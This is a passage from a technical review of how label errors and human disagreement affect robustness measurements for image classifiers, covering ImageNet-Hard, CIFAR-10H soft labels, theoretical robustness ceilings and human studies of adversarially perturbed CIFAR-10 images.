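*Hard or Mislabeled?* recalculated effective robustness on ImageNet-Hard after correcting its labels. It fitted a baseline to 67 supervised classifiers, once with the original labels and once with the corrected ones. It took corrections from ReImageNet for the half of the images that come from ImageNet. For the rest, mostly sketches and ObjectNet photographs, it added a class when both judge models rejected the original label and agreed on a replacement.

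| Images | Zero-shot image-text models, original answers (points) | Same models, corrected answers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet-Hard | −3.7 | +2.1 |
| ImageNet half, corrected by people | −12.5 | −8.4 |
| Other sources, corrected by models | +6.5 | +14.7 |

The figures are averages over 22 models similar to CLIP. These models appear less robust than supervised models with the original labels, but more robust with the corrected ones. The change from a negative to a positive average depends on the judge models' corrections, which were chosen from options that an image-text model had helped propose. On the half that people corrected, the average rose by 4.1 points but stayed negative.

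The negative values may arise partly because ImageNet-Hard's creators selected images that CLIP could not classify, which puts similar models at a disadvantage. The study suggests that the wrong labels might therefore lower the scores of image-text models the most, but does not test this.

The study left the original ImageNet labels uncorrected in both calculations. Correcting them too would probably lower the image-text models' scores again, because these models gain more accuracy than supervised models from better ImageNet labels, and the baseline would then predict higher accuracy for them. The +2.1 is therefore not a final measure of their robustness.

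Corrections affected the ranking by effective robustness much more than the ranking by accuracy. Kendall's $\tau$ between the old and new accuracy rankings was 0.90, so about 5 percent of pairs of models changed order. For effective robustness it was 0.51, so about a quarter did. This is expected, because effective robustness subtracts a prediction that removes most of the differences between models, and label effects make up a larger part of what remains.

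### When wrong training labels reverse the trend

Effective robustness is easiest to interpret when models' accuracies on the original and shifted distributions follow a clear trend. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels in the training data can reverse this trend, so that models with higher accuracy on the original distribution have lower accuracy on the shifted one.

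One experiment used satellite images of 30 kinds of places and objects. The researchers built a training set in which the class was linked to the geographic region, and added label noise with a probability of 0.5. They trained more than 400 networks with different sizes and settings. Among networks that had memorised every training label, including the wrong ones, those with higher original accuracy tended to have lower shifted accuracy. The relationship was positive without the added noise, and positive but weaker for networks that trained on the noisy labels but stopped before memorising them all.

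Memorising wrong labels can make a model less robust to distribution shift. Suppose, in a simplified case, that each example has 300 features and only one determines the class. A model that uses this feature alone gets every correctly labelled example right but cannot reproduce the wrong labels. To memorise those, it must give weight to some of the 299 irrelevant features. This has little effect on accuracy on new data from the same source, where the irrelevant features vary at random and their effects tend to cancel out. If a shift moves many of them in a harmful direction at once, the small effects add up and can change the model's prediction.

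In the team's simulations, accuracy on the original data rose as the training set grew, but accuracy on the shifted data fell. A larger training set with the same share of wrong labels contains more of them for the model to memorise.

ImageNet models have not shown such a reversal on ImageNet-V2, where the trend is close to a rising straight line. The noise added in the satellite experiment was random and far more common than the wrong labels in ImageNet's validation set, which make up roughly 12 percent. Many of ImageNet's errors follow a pattern, such as tigers labelled "tiger cat", so a model can learn them without memorising individual images. These errors are more likely to move particular models off the line than to reverse its direction.

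## Human disagreement on CIFAR-10 and the robustness ceilings computed from it

At 32 by 32 pixels, some CIFAR-10 images do not clearly show what they contain, so a model will sometimes miss the recorded label even without an attack. Two pairs of researchers have estimated the highest robust accuracy that any model could reach under this uncertainty. Their estimates are about 82 percent and about 67 percent, for different limits on the perturbation. A third group found that the images in the dataset impose no such ceiling.

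### About 50 answers for every test image

Peterson and colleagues measured the disagreement by asking 2,571 Mechanical Turk workers to classify the CIFAR-10 test images. Each worker saw 200 images, 20 from each class, and clicked one of ten class names arranged around the picture. The team asked for quick and accurate answers but set no time limit. After every 20 images, the team checked attention with an obvious picture, and it dropped 14 workers who got fewer than 75 percent of these right. The remaining workers gave 511,400 answers, an average of 51 per image, which make up the CIFAR-10H dataset.

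With 50 answers each, three images recorded as "cat" might have these soft labels:

| Image | Cat | Dog | Deer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Unclear | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Misleading | 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.04 |

*Is one annotation enough?* (Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues, 2022) shows images labeled "cat" for which anywhere from 4 to 100 percent of annotators' answers were "cat". For four of these images, the most common answer was another animal.

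Most images are much clearer than that. Schmarje and colleagues report that, on average, 95.4 percent of the answers for an image agree with the most popular one, and Peterson and colleagues found most of the disagreement in about 30 percent of the images.

The remaining 4.6 percent is also an estimate of the Bayes error, which would cap top-1 accuracy at 95.4 percent. But the best model that Recht and colleagues tested scored 98.4 percent. The estimate is too high because the workers saw only the shrunken images, while the recorded labels come from the full-size ones.

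Some of the disagreement probably comes from haste. The task took 15 minutes on average, or about 4.5 seconds per image. Peterson and colleagues did not vary the time or the image size, so it is unclear from their data how much of the disagreement would disappear with a longer look or a sharper image.

Random slips would be spread over all the images, so they cannot easily explain why most of the disagreement falls on 30 percent of them. The nine graduate students in the CIFAR-10.1 study also disagreed with the recorded label on more than a fifth of the hardest images, which suggests that careless crowd workers are not the main cause. But hasty annotators may make most of their errors on the hard images, where a second look would help.

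Even rare accidental answers matter if a calculation treats any disagreement as real uncertainty. If each of the 51 answers for an image had a 1 percent chance of being accidentally wrong, about 40 percent of clear images ($1 - 0.99^{51}$) would have at least one wrong answer.

### Training on soft labels

Peterson and colleagues then tested whether soft labels make better training data. They trained eight network designs with the recorded labels and again with the soft ones. In both cases, training minimised the cross-entropy

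$$-\sum_c p(c)\,\log m(c),$$

where $p(c)$ is the label's probability for class $c$ and $m(c)$ is the model's. With a recorded label, the network does best by putting all its probability on one class. With the unclear image in the table, it does best by giving 0.54 to "cat" and 0.40 to "dog".

Only the 10,000 test images have soft labels, so the team trained each network on 9,000 of them and tested it on the 50,000 training images. With so little training data, the networks trained on recorded labels averaged only 83.5 percent accuracy. Soft labels raised this to 84.5 percent.

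The most distant test set, ImageNet-Far, consists of shrunken ImageNet photographs of related things, such as gazelles for "deer" and zebras for "horse". Soft labels raised average accuracy there from 49.4 to 51.4 percent, and they helped every network on every test set, including CIFAR-10.1.

Training on soft labels seems to have made the networks of Peterson and colleagues slightly more accurate on all the test sets, with little sign of extra robustness to distribution shift. Peterson and colleagues conclude that soft labels help more as the test images become less like the training images, because the gain in percentage points doubles. But a point is easier to gain near 50 percent accuracy than near 84 percent, and on the probit scale the two gains are almost the same, at 0.04 and 0.05.

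Cross-entropy improved more than accuracy, falling by 29 percent on CIFAR-10 and 38 percent on ImageNet-Far. The networks trained on soft labels were much less confident when they were wrong, which lowers cross-entropy even if the predicted class stays the same.

A second experiment compared several kinds of soft label. The team trained the networks first on the usual 50,000 images and then on the test images. In one version, every image in a class had that class's average soft label. The table shows the cross-entropy (lower is better) of two of the networks on CIFAR-10.1.

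| Labels in the second stage | VGG | PyramidNet |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded labels | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| One soft label per class | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| One soft label per image | 0.48 | 0.34 |

Class-average labels, which reflect that cats in general resemble dogs, gave these two networks nearly all the benefit on new images. Labels for individual images, which also show which cats resemble dogs, added little or nothing. They did help the networks predict how people would answer. VGG's cross-entropy against people's answers on held-out images was 0.34 with individual labels and 0.42 with class averages.

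### What soft labels did against attacks

The team attacked the networks from the second experiment with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes all the intensities in a single step, and with projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack with many small steps described earlier. The published results use a limit of 4, presumably out of 255, which is half the usual limit for CIFAR-10.

After FGSM, accuracy averaged 24.5 percent for networks trained on soft labels and 20.8 percent for those trained only on recorded labels. Accuracy was higher with soft labels for five of the eight designs, lower for two and unchanged for one. The largest gain was from 17 to 29 percent. PGD almost eliminated this advantage, reducing accuracy to 1 percent with soft labels and 0 percent without.

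The loss rose more slowly under PGD for the networks trained on soft labels, and Peterson and colleagues take this as a sign that these networks are harder to attack. But a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean fewer errors, because a wrong answer given with 60 percent confidence has a much lower loss than one given with 99 percent confidence. They used only FGSM and PGD, and their paper came out before RobustBench and its sequence of four attacks. A stronger attack could hardly change the conclusion, because PGD had already reduced accuracy to almost zero.

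### A ceiling from label uncertainty

Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, used CIFAR-10H to estimate how robust any classifier could be. They start with a score for how poorly the recorded label describes an image. If $\eta_c$ is the share of people who chose the recorded class $c$, and $\eta_{y'}$ the share who chose another class $y'$, the score is

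$$u = 1 - \eta_c + \max_{y' \neq c} \eta_{y'}.$$

For the three cats in the first table, this gives 0 for the clear image, $1 - 0.54 + 0.40 = 0.86$ for the unclear one and $1 - 0.04 + 0.92 = 1.88$ for the misleading one. A score of 1 means another class was chosen as often as the recorded one, and the maximum of 2 means everyone chose the same other class.

More than 80 percent of the test images score below 0.1, and about 2 percent, or roughly 200 images, score above 0.7. The paper also reports about 400 images above 1.2, which cannot be right if only about 200 exceed 0.7.

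The ceiling itself comes from a geometric argument. Let $E$ be the set of images that a classifier gets wrong, and let $E_\varepsilon$ be the set of all images within the perturbation limit $\varepsilon$ of some image in $E$. An attacker who starts anywhere in $E_\varepsilon$ can reach an error. The classifier's adversarial risk, the probability that an attack succeeds, is therefore the probability of $E_\varepsilon$. Any classifier with an error rate of at least $\alpha$ must have an adversarial risk of at least

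$$\min_{E}\; \Pr(E_\varepsilon) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr(E) \ge \alpha.$$

In many dimensions, a great deal of probability can lie just outside even the most compact error region. This is called concentration of measure. Suppose that images were points in 3,072 dimensions, normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in every direction. A typical point would be about 55 units from the centre. The error region that grows least is everything beyond a flat boundary. If that region contains 5 percent of the points, a perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ raises the risk to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(0.05) + \varepsilon)$. For $\varepsilon = 2$, which is small compared with 55, the risk is 64 percent.

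Real images are much less concentrated. Earlier methods that did not use labels put the robustness ceiling on CIFAR-10 at about 90 percent for classifiers that misclassify at least 8 percent of unperturbed images, with perturbations limited to the usual 8/255. Zhang and Evans object that these methods can place the errors where no sensible model would make them. In a simple case with two classes, the error region that grows least under perturbation is deep inside one class, whereas real models tend to fail near the boundary between the classes.

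They therefore required the images in $E$ to have an average uncertainty score of at least 0.17. The average for all test images is below 0.1, but the images that the leading RobustBench models misclassified averaged between 0.17 and 0.23. They used half of the test images to search for a region that meets this condition and grows as little as possible, building it step by step from boxes around images. They then measured its growth on the other half.

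For a model with an error rate of at least 8 percent on unperturbed images, the ceiling on robust accuracy is about 82 percent. The best model at the time had an error rate of about 8 percent and a robust accuracy of 66 percent, so this ceiling would explain only part of its failures.

The ceiling depends heavily on the assumed error rate. For classifiers with at least 5 percent error, the estimates are much higher:

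| Perturbation limit | Ceiling without labels (%) | Ceiling with label uncertainty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 93.9 ± 0.3 | 92.6 ± 1.1 |
| 8/255 | 92.4 ± 0.3 | 91.0 ± 1.0 |
| 16/255 | 87.9 ± 1.2 | 83.8 ± 2.4 |

The margins are standard deviations over five runs. At 8/255, label uncertainty lowers the ceiling by 1.4 points, little more than the variation between runs. Assuming an error rate of 8 percent instead of 5 lowers it by about nine points. For a classifier that made no errors, the argument would give a ceiling of 100 percent.

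The 82 percent ceiling is also an estimate, not a proven bound. If the search misses the region that grows least, the computed risk is too high and the ceiling too low. The ceiling applies only to models that make the same kind of errors as the 2021 models.

Zhang and Evans suggest that uncertain images may explain the weakness of current models more fundamentally than concentration does. In another of their experiments, the most uncertain images could explain only a small part of this weakness. When an adversarially trained model skipped the 2 percent of test images with uncertainty scores above 0.7, its robust accuracy rose from 59.5 to 60.4 percent. Even if the model had failed on all of these images, they would account for only 2 of the 40.5 percentage points it lost. Milder uncertainty in other images may explain more.

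### Certified robust accuracy

The second ceiling is on certified robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and for which a verification method proves that no permitted perturbation changes the prediction. This is a lower bound on the model's true robust accuracy, because the model may be robust on other images too. Attacks give an upper bound.

One way to obtain such guarantees is randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) notes that these guarantees hold with high probability, not with certainty. They usually cover perturbations up to a given total length. Covering every change of up to 2/255 per intensity requires a length of $\sqrt{3072} \times 2/255 = 0.435$.

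*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020) used this method to reach a certified accuracy of 62.6 percent on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. At the usual 8/255, the smoothing results collected in *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) were only 24 to 25 percent.

In *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, Zhang and Sun (2024) observe that the best certified accuracy at 2/255 rose only from 53.89 percent in 2017 to 62.84 percent in 2023, and ask whether the data themselves set a limit.

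### How perturbations enlarge the unavoidable error

Suppose images are points spread evenly along a line from 0 to 2, with cats below 1 and dogs above it. Every label is certain, so the Bayes error is zero. A classifier that switches from "cat" to "dog" at 1 is right on every unperturbed point. But an attacker who can move each point by up to 0.1 can push any point between 0.9 and 1.1 across the boundary, which is 10 percent of the data.

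Moving the point where the classifier switches from cat to dog does not improve its robust accuracy. If it switches at 1.05, it becomes robust on the cats between 0.9 and 0.95 but stops being robust on the dogs between 1.1 and 1.15. No classifier can exceed 90 percent robust accuracy here, even though the labels contain no uncertainty.

Zhang and Sun describe this as blurring the data. They spread each point's label evenly over the positions the attacker can reach, and prove that this never lowers the Bayes error. In the example, the blurred cats and dogs overlap between 0.9 and 1.1, and the Bayes error rises from 0 to 2.5 percent. Robustness requires the right answer at every reachable position, so they also count the points close enough to the blurred boundary for an attacker to push across it, which gives the full 10 percent.

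The calculation worked well on Moons, an artificial two-dimensional dataset whose distribution is known exactly. Blurring raised its Bayes error from 8.54 to 9.24 percent. The ceiling on robust accuracy was 85.72 percent, and a network trained for certified robustness reached 84.24 percent.

For CIFAR-10, the ceiling is 67.49 percent at a perturbation limit of 2/255, a quarter of the limit in the Zhang and Evans estimate. The network Zhang and Sun trained reached a certified accuracy of 60.12 percent.

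This ceiling is much less certain than the one for Moons, because nobody knows the distribution of CIFAR-10 images. Zhang and Sun approximated it by kernel density estimation, which replaces each image with a smooth bump and adds the bumps together. They did not use people's answers in this estimate. The classes overlap more as the bumps get wider, and with 3,072 dimensions and only 5,000 training images per class, there is little data to show what lies between the images.

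RobustBench results also suggest that the 67.49 percent ceiling at 2/255 is too low. The top model in early 2021 had a robust accuracy of 66.56 percent at 8/255. Every change allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so the model's robust accuracy must be at least as high at 2/255. To stay under the ceiling, it would have to rise by less than one percentage point when the attacker's limit falls from 8/255 to 2/255. The attacks may have missed some failures at 8/255, so these results do not disprove the ceiling.

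Zhang and Sun also consider a stricter definition, under which no classifier can be robust on an image with an uncertain label, because any answer will sometimes be wrong. The same applies to every image that an attacker could change into an uncertain one. If the labels between 0.95 and 1.05 in the example were uncertain, the unavoidable region would run from 0.85 to 1.15 and contain 15 percent of the data. Standard robustness tests are less strict because they compare the model's answers with one recorded label.

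### Images with different labels are far apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) reached the opposite conclusion in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* by finding, for every image, the closest training image with a different label. They measured distance as the largest difference in any one pixel intensity, the same measure used to limit the attacker's changes.

| Dataset | Usual perturbation limit | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
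|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Pixel intensities here run from 0 to 1, so 0.031 is about 8/255. Every CIFAR-10 test image differs from every training image of another class by at least 56/255 in at least one intensity. Changing both images by up to 8/255 per intensity would reduce that difference by at most 16/255.

Yang and colleagues prove that a perfect robust classifier exists whenever the distance between classes is at least $2r$ and the attacker can move an image by at most $r$. The classifier measures the distance from an image to the nearest member of each class and picks the closest class. For an unperturbed cat image, the distance to the cat class is 0 and the distance to any other class is at least $2r$. If an attacker moves the image by less than $r$, it stays within $r$ of the cat class and more than $r$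 from every other class, so the classifier still labels it "cat". For the CIFAR-10 training images, $r$ can be as large as 0.106, more than three times the usual limit on perturbations.

The table excludes three pairs of duplicates with different labels and two very noisy images from Restricted ImageNet, which uses only some of ImageNet's classes. In the full ImageNet dataset, the smallest distance is zero for the 797 validation images that also appear in the training set under another label.

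A classifier can exist in theory and still be impossible to learn from the available data. The proof assumes that the classifier has access to every member of each class, including the test images. The measurements show that every test image is far from the training images of other classes, but not that it is close to any of its own class. Images with 3,072 intensities are often far apart, because one very different intensity is enough to separate them. Randomly assigned labels would probably pass the same test, except where two images are near-duplicates.

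In the team's experiments, a network trained with Mądry and colleagues' method had a robust accuracy of about 93 percent on the CIFAR-10 training images but only 43.5 percent on the test images. Networks can therefore fit most of the training images robustly, but this robustness often does not extend to new images.

Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, reduced the problem for some methods. Adding it to TRADES, a method that penalises changes in the network's output near each training image, raised robust test accuracy from 48.6 to 52.3 percent and narrowed the gap between training and test images from 43 to 26 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from current training methods, not from the data. The results support this for the images in the dataset but do not rule out a limit on new images.

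### Why a ceiling and a perfect classifier can both exist

Yang and colleagues' proof applies to a finite set of images, while Zhang and Sun's ceiling applies to every image the same process could produce. In the example with cats and dogs on a line, the two classes touch, so no classifier can be robust on more than 90 percent of all points. But if we draw five cats and five dogs at random, the gap between the closest cat and dog is 0.33 on average, which is wider than the 0.2 an attacker needs to confuse them. A perfect robust classifier will usually exist for those ten points. With 100 of each, the average gap is 0.02, well below 0.2.

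Images from different classes among CIFAR-10's 60,000 can be far apart even if the full classes touch, because it could take an enormous number of images to close the gaps in 3,072 dimensions. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not establish perfect robustness on the whole distribution, but they argue that any close pairs must be rare, since none turned up in the test set.

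The same distances show that all of Zhang and Sun's estimated 32.5 percent of unavoidable error comes from the probability their density estimate places between and around the training images. Their formula blurs the data twice by 2/255. If it used only the training images themselves, two images with different labels would have to be within about 0.03 of each other to produce any unavoidable error. The closest such pair is 0.212 apart, so the ceiling would be 100 percent.

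Zhang and Sun reply to the separation argument by saying that photographs lose information, so some uncertainty is inevitable. They point out that people disagreed on more than a third of the images in CIFAR-10H. That count includes images with a single stray vote, and people who slipped on 1 percent of their answers could produce a count that high without any real uncertainty. Disagreement about one image also does not show that an image with a different label lies within the attacker's reach.

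But the disagreement does reveal that Yang and colleagues' argument assumes every recorded label is correct and certain. For the unclear cat with 54 percent of the votes, their classifier answers "cat" under every permitted perturbation, even if some would lead most people to answer "dog". It would also answer "cat" for every permitted perturbation of the misleading image that 92 percent of people call a dog. The proof guarantees agreement with the recorded labels, which is what robust accuracy measures, but not with how people would label the perturbed images.

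## Adversarial images on CIFAR-10 that people also misread

Robust accuracy is a fair measure only if people would still give each perturbed image its recorded label. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people the perturbed CIFAR-10 images that their best model had misclassified, and people misread more than a third. The team estimates that people would score about 90 percent on the whole perturbed test set, and forecasts that model accuracy will level off at about the same figure as models grow.

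### Why the forecasts level off

Adversarial training works better with larger networks and more data, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. The team therefore used synthetic images from seven generators, and trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million images. It measured the quality of each generator by its FID, a statistical distance between synthetic and real images that is 0 for a perfect match. The FIDs ranged from 1.65 to 35.54.

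The team then fitted formulas that predict a network's loss after an attack. In the one behind its main forecast, $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training pictures and $q$ their FID:

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+q)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+q)^{0.16}.$$

A straight line fitted to the same networks gives robust accuracy as $1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$, where $L$ is the loss. The table shows the results of both formulas for the team's best network, which has 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images, and then shows how they change as the limits are removed one after another.

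| Case | Loss from network size | Loss from amount of data | Remaining loss | Predicted robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best network, FID of 1.65 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.56 | 74 |
| Unlimited size and data, same FID | 0 | 0 | 0.56 | 84 |
| Unlimited size and data, FID of 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.48 | 90 |

Halving the first loss takes about 18 times as many parameters, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images. The team estimates that reaching human accuracy would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024, even with unlimited data of perfect quality.

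The 90 percent figure is a long extrapolation, since no network in the study got beyond the mid-70s in percentage terms. The formula also includes a constant term, so it predicts a plateau unless the fit sets that term to zero. Another of the team's formulas, which treats data quality differently, has a constant of 0.52 instead of 0.48. The same conversion gives a plateau of 87 percent for that formula.

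### Robust accuracy since 2024

The best network scored 93.68 percent on clean images and 73.71 percent after AutoAttack, the sequence of four attacks that RobustBench uses. The previous record was 71.07 percent. The network was still first on the leaderboard in April 2026.

Three later attempts came close. *MeanSparse* (2024) modified the same network after training and seemed to beat it until a stronger attack lowered the modified network's score. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trained networks to imitate the internal features of an image generator. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026) added random noise to each image and then smoothed the image before classifying it. Randomness can make the standard AutoAttack unreliable, so the version for randomized defences is a better test of this last network.

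| Source | Clean accuracy (%) | Standard AutoAttack (%) | Lowest reported robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68 | 73.71 | 73.71 |
| *MeanSparse* | 93.60 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| Stalder and colleagues | 90.12 | 74.32 | 73.00 |
| *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* | 95.13 | 72.03 | 72.03 |

The record has therefore hardly moved in two years. Stalder and colleagues found that their method added about nine points to a small network but only three to a large one, and suggest that the human limit of about 90 percent may be one reason. That limit can explain little of the difference, because the large network was still far below it. They also suggest, more plausibly, that large networks may learn something similar to the noise and smoothing on their own.

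### What people saw in the perturbed images

The human study used all 2,629 test images that the best network misclassified after AutoAttack. Three members of the research team labelled them at home or in the office, in batches of 100 and with no time limit. For each image, they chose one of the ten classes and marked their confidence as low or high. They saw the perturbed version first and the clean version after answering. GPT-4 also labelled the perturbed versions.

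On average, the three people gave the recorded label for about 1,675 of the perturbed images, or 64 percent. GPT-4 did so for 1,160, or 44 percent. To get a score for the whole test set, the team assumed that people would correctly label all 7,371 images that the network had classified correctly:

$$\frac{7{,}371 + 1{,}675}{10{,}000} \approx 90.5\%.$$

The often-quoted 10 percent is the remainder from this calculation, rounded up. It is an average error rate, so it includes images that one person misread and the other two recognised.

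The team also counted invalid adversarial images, meaning perturbed images that no longer fit their recorded label. It counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labellers chose the recorded label, or if one chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727, or 7.3 percent of the test set, were invalid. If all four labellers picked classes at random with low confidence, an image would pass about 5 percent of the time.

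On 39 percent of the invalid images, or about 280, most people gave the same wrong answer as the network. The team calls these images deceptive. In one, a horse had acquired the features of a dog. In the rest of the invalid images, which the team calls ambiguous, people could not make out any object clearly.

### Images that were unclear before the attack

An image can fail the validity rule even if the attack did not change it. The rule depends only on people's answers to the perturbed version, so it also rejects images that were unreadable or mislabelled from the start. The 2,629 images include about 632 test images that the network misclassified without any attack. AutoAttack perturbs only images that a model still classifies correctly, so people may have seen these 632 unchanged.

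The answers for the clean versions help separate the two causes. People's accuracy was 25 percent lower on the perturbed versions than on the clean ones. They therefore labelled about 89 percent of the clean versions correctly if the figure means percentage points, or about 85 percent if it means a relative fall. The average person misread roughly 300 to 400 of the images when clean and 950 when perturbed.

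The attack therefore added about 560 to 660 misreadings per person, or 6 to 7 percent of the test set. People would have misread the other 3 to 4 percent without it. Even if the 727 invalid images included all of the roughly 200 test images that Zhang and Evans found highly uncertain, the attack would still be responsible for more than 500.

The order of the images makes this comparison less certain. Someone who had just called a perturbed horse a dog might have repeated that answer for the clean version, or might have recognised the horse because they were seeing it a second time. Showing each person only one version of an image would avoid both effects.

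### How far the best model is from people

If 10 percent of the perturbed images no longer fit their labels, a model that always agrees with people will score about 90 percent. A model at 74 percent is then 16 points below human level, not 26. If the count of 727 invalid images is used instead, human level is about 93 percent and the gap is 19 points.

Bartoldson and colleagues propose leaving the invalid images out of the test. This raises the scores but hardly changes the distance between them:

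| Images scored | Best network (%) | Estimated human average (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 73.71 | 90.46 | 16.75 |
| The 9,273 counted as valid | 79.49 | 96.46 | 16.97 |

The difference stays the same because people also misread nearly all the invalid images. Judging from the table, people gave the recorded label for only about 14 percent of them, not much above the 10 percent expected from random guessing. The network's higher score is partly due to the team checking only images that the network had got wrong, since removing some of those could not lower its accuracy.

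The human score also does not show what a model with human judgement would score in a standard test. AutoAttack searched for perturbations that changed this network's answers, and people then saw the resulting images. Against a model that always agreed with people, it would search for perturbations that changed the human answer and would probably find more of them, so the model might score well below 90 percent. Bartoldson and colleagues likewise say that their figures do not show how people would perform under a direct attack.

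For the same reason, the close match between the human score and the predicted plateau is weak evidence that they share a cause. The human score comes from attacks on a network with 74 percent robust accuracy, while the plateau is a forecast for attacks on networks that do not exist. The human score also includes mistakes that people made on clean images.

### How far the estimate can be trusted

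Three people are a small sample, and all three belonged to the team that ran the study. They knew CIFAR-10 well, which should have helped them, but they also knew that the images were manipulated. Still, each person's accuracy fell by at least 21 percent. Adding GPT-4 as a fourth labeller can only have lowered the number of invalid images, because its answers could help an image pass but not make it fail.

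Nobody labelled the 7,371 images on which the attack had failed. People would probably find most, but not all, of them easy. If people misread 3 percent of them, their overall score would fall from 90.5 to about 88 percent. The attack might also have changed what people see in some of these images without changing the network's answer, and the study would have missed those cases.

The biggest limit on the estimate is that the perturbations depend on the network under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which images made by attacking ordinary networks fooled people only when they had little time to look. Images made by attacking robust networks fooled people more easily. This may be because a robust network ignores most meaningless pixel changes, so an attack has to alter the object's visible shape or texture.

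The 727 invalid images are therefore specific to one network. A less robust network makes more errors under attack, but people may recognise a larger share of the images that fool it. It would be wrong to add 10 points to every leaderboard score, or to use the same list of invalid images for every model.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes a similar effect on CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes. Fort was checking other researchers' attack, which had reduced his defence's accuracy to almost zero. Their program repeatedly used the perturbed image as its new starting point, so the changes added up to as much as 160/255, although the limit was 8/255.

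With the limit enforced, accuracy under attack was above 20 percent, and some of the successful attacks also changed what people saw. Fort showed two such images to a lecture audience with a short list of possible classes. Most people agreed with the model that a perturbed image of a house showed a road and that a perturbed image of the sea showed a mountain. Changes within 8/255 can therefore also mislead people when the images come from a second dataset and the attack targets a different kind of model. The demonstration doesn't measure how often this happens, because it used only two selected images and a short list of answers.

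*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) and Stalder and colleagues both cite the 90 percent figure as background without measuring it again. The original team put 25 of its images online in the *Human Perception Robustness Quiz*, where anyone can label the perturbed and clean versions. A larger study would need participants who did not know which images had been attacked, and images from several models, including ones on which the attack failed.

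### When a model keeps the old answer

When a perturbed image of a horse looks like a dog to people, a model is still marked correct only if it answers "horse". To reach 100 percent robust accuracy, a model would therefore have to disagree with people on every invalid image.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) had already studied this second kind of mistake in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They looked for small perturbations that change the class people see but not the model's answer. They argue that if a model keeps its answer under every change up to some limit, and that limit is larger than the smallest change that would make people see a new class, the model must misclassify the image that now belongs to the new class. If the limit is smaller, the model may still change its answer in response to larger changes that don't affect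 the class people see.

They tested this on MNIST, a dataset of small handwritten digits, because networks could already withstand large perturbations on it. For each of 100 digits, their program searched slightly shifted and rotated training images for a similar image of a different digit. It then altered the original to look more like that image, within the permitted limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unmodified. An attack counted as successful if at least 70 percent of people agreed on a new label.

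| Largest change per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1 | Automatic attack succeeded (%) | Attack by hand succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21 | 26 |
| 0.4 | 37 | 88 |

One tested network had a certified robust accuracy of 87 percent for changes of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered digits, it gave the original label 96 percent of the time but agreed with people only 63 percent of the time. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12 percent of the time. The certificate was mathematically correct, but it guaranteed that the network would give the original label even where people saw a different digit.

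An undefended network matched people's labels on 51 percent of the images whose label the automatic attack had changed within the 0.4 limit, compared with 8 to 27 percent for the robust networks. Networks that were more robust to standard attacks missed real changes of digit more often.

The limits in this experiment are far larger than the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10, since 0.4 equals 102/255. Tramèr and colleagues expected the same conflict on harder datasets once models became robust enough. They cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10. The images in the 2024 study stay within 8/255, which suggests that the conflict now occurs within the standard limit.

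Adversarial training may also teach models to ignore real changes in what an image shows. Bartoldson and colleagues applied the weaker attack used in training to the horse that AutoAttack had turned into a dog. The result looked to people like a horse, a dog or a mixture of the two. Training on such an image with the label "horse" rewards the network for ignoring the dog. The team suggests removing invalid images from training as well as from tests, but has only preliminary examples of the problem.

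### Scoring only valid images

A fair test would need people to check the perturbed images separately for each model, because the images differ between models. For the best network, three people checked more than 2,600 images, and there would be more to check for weaker networks. *SCOOTER* (2025) provides a framework for such human checks, but it is designed for attacks without a fixed limit on the size of the change.

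A program could check the images only if it recognised them at least as well as people do. GPT-4 did not in 2024, and would have rejected many images that people could still recognise.

Restricting the attack to valid images has a similar problem. It would need a distance measure under which every image is closer to images of its own class than to images of any other class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a measure is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because one could then classify any image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

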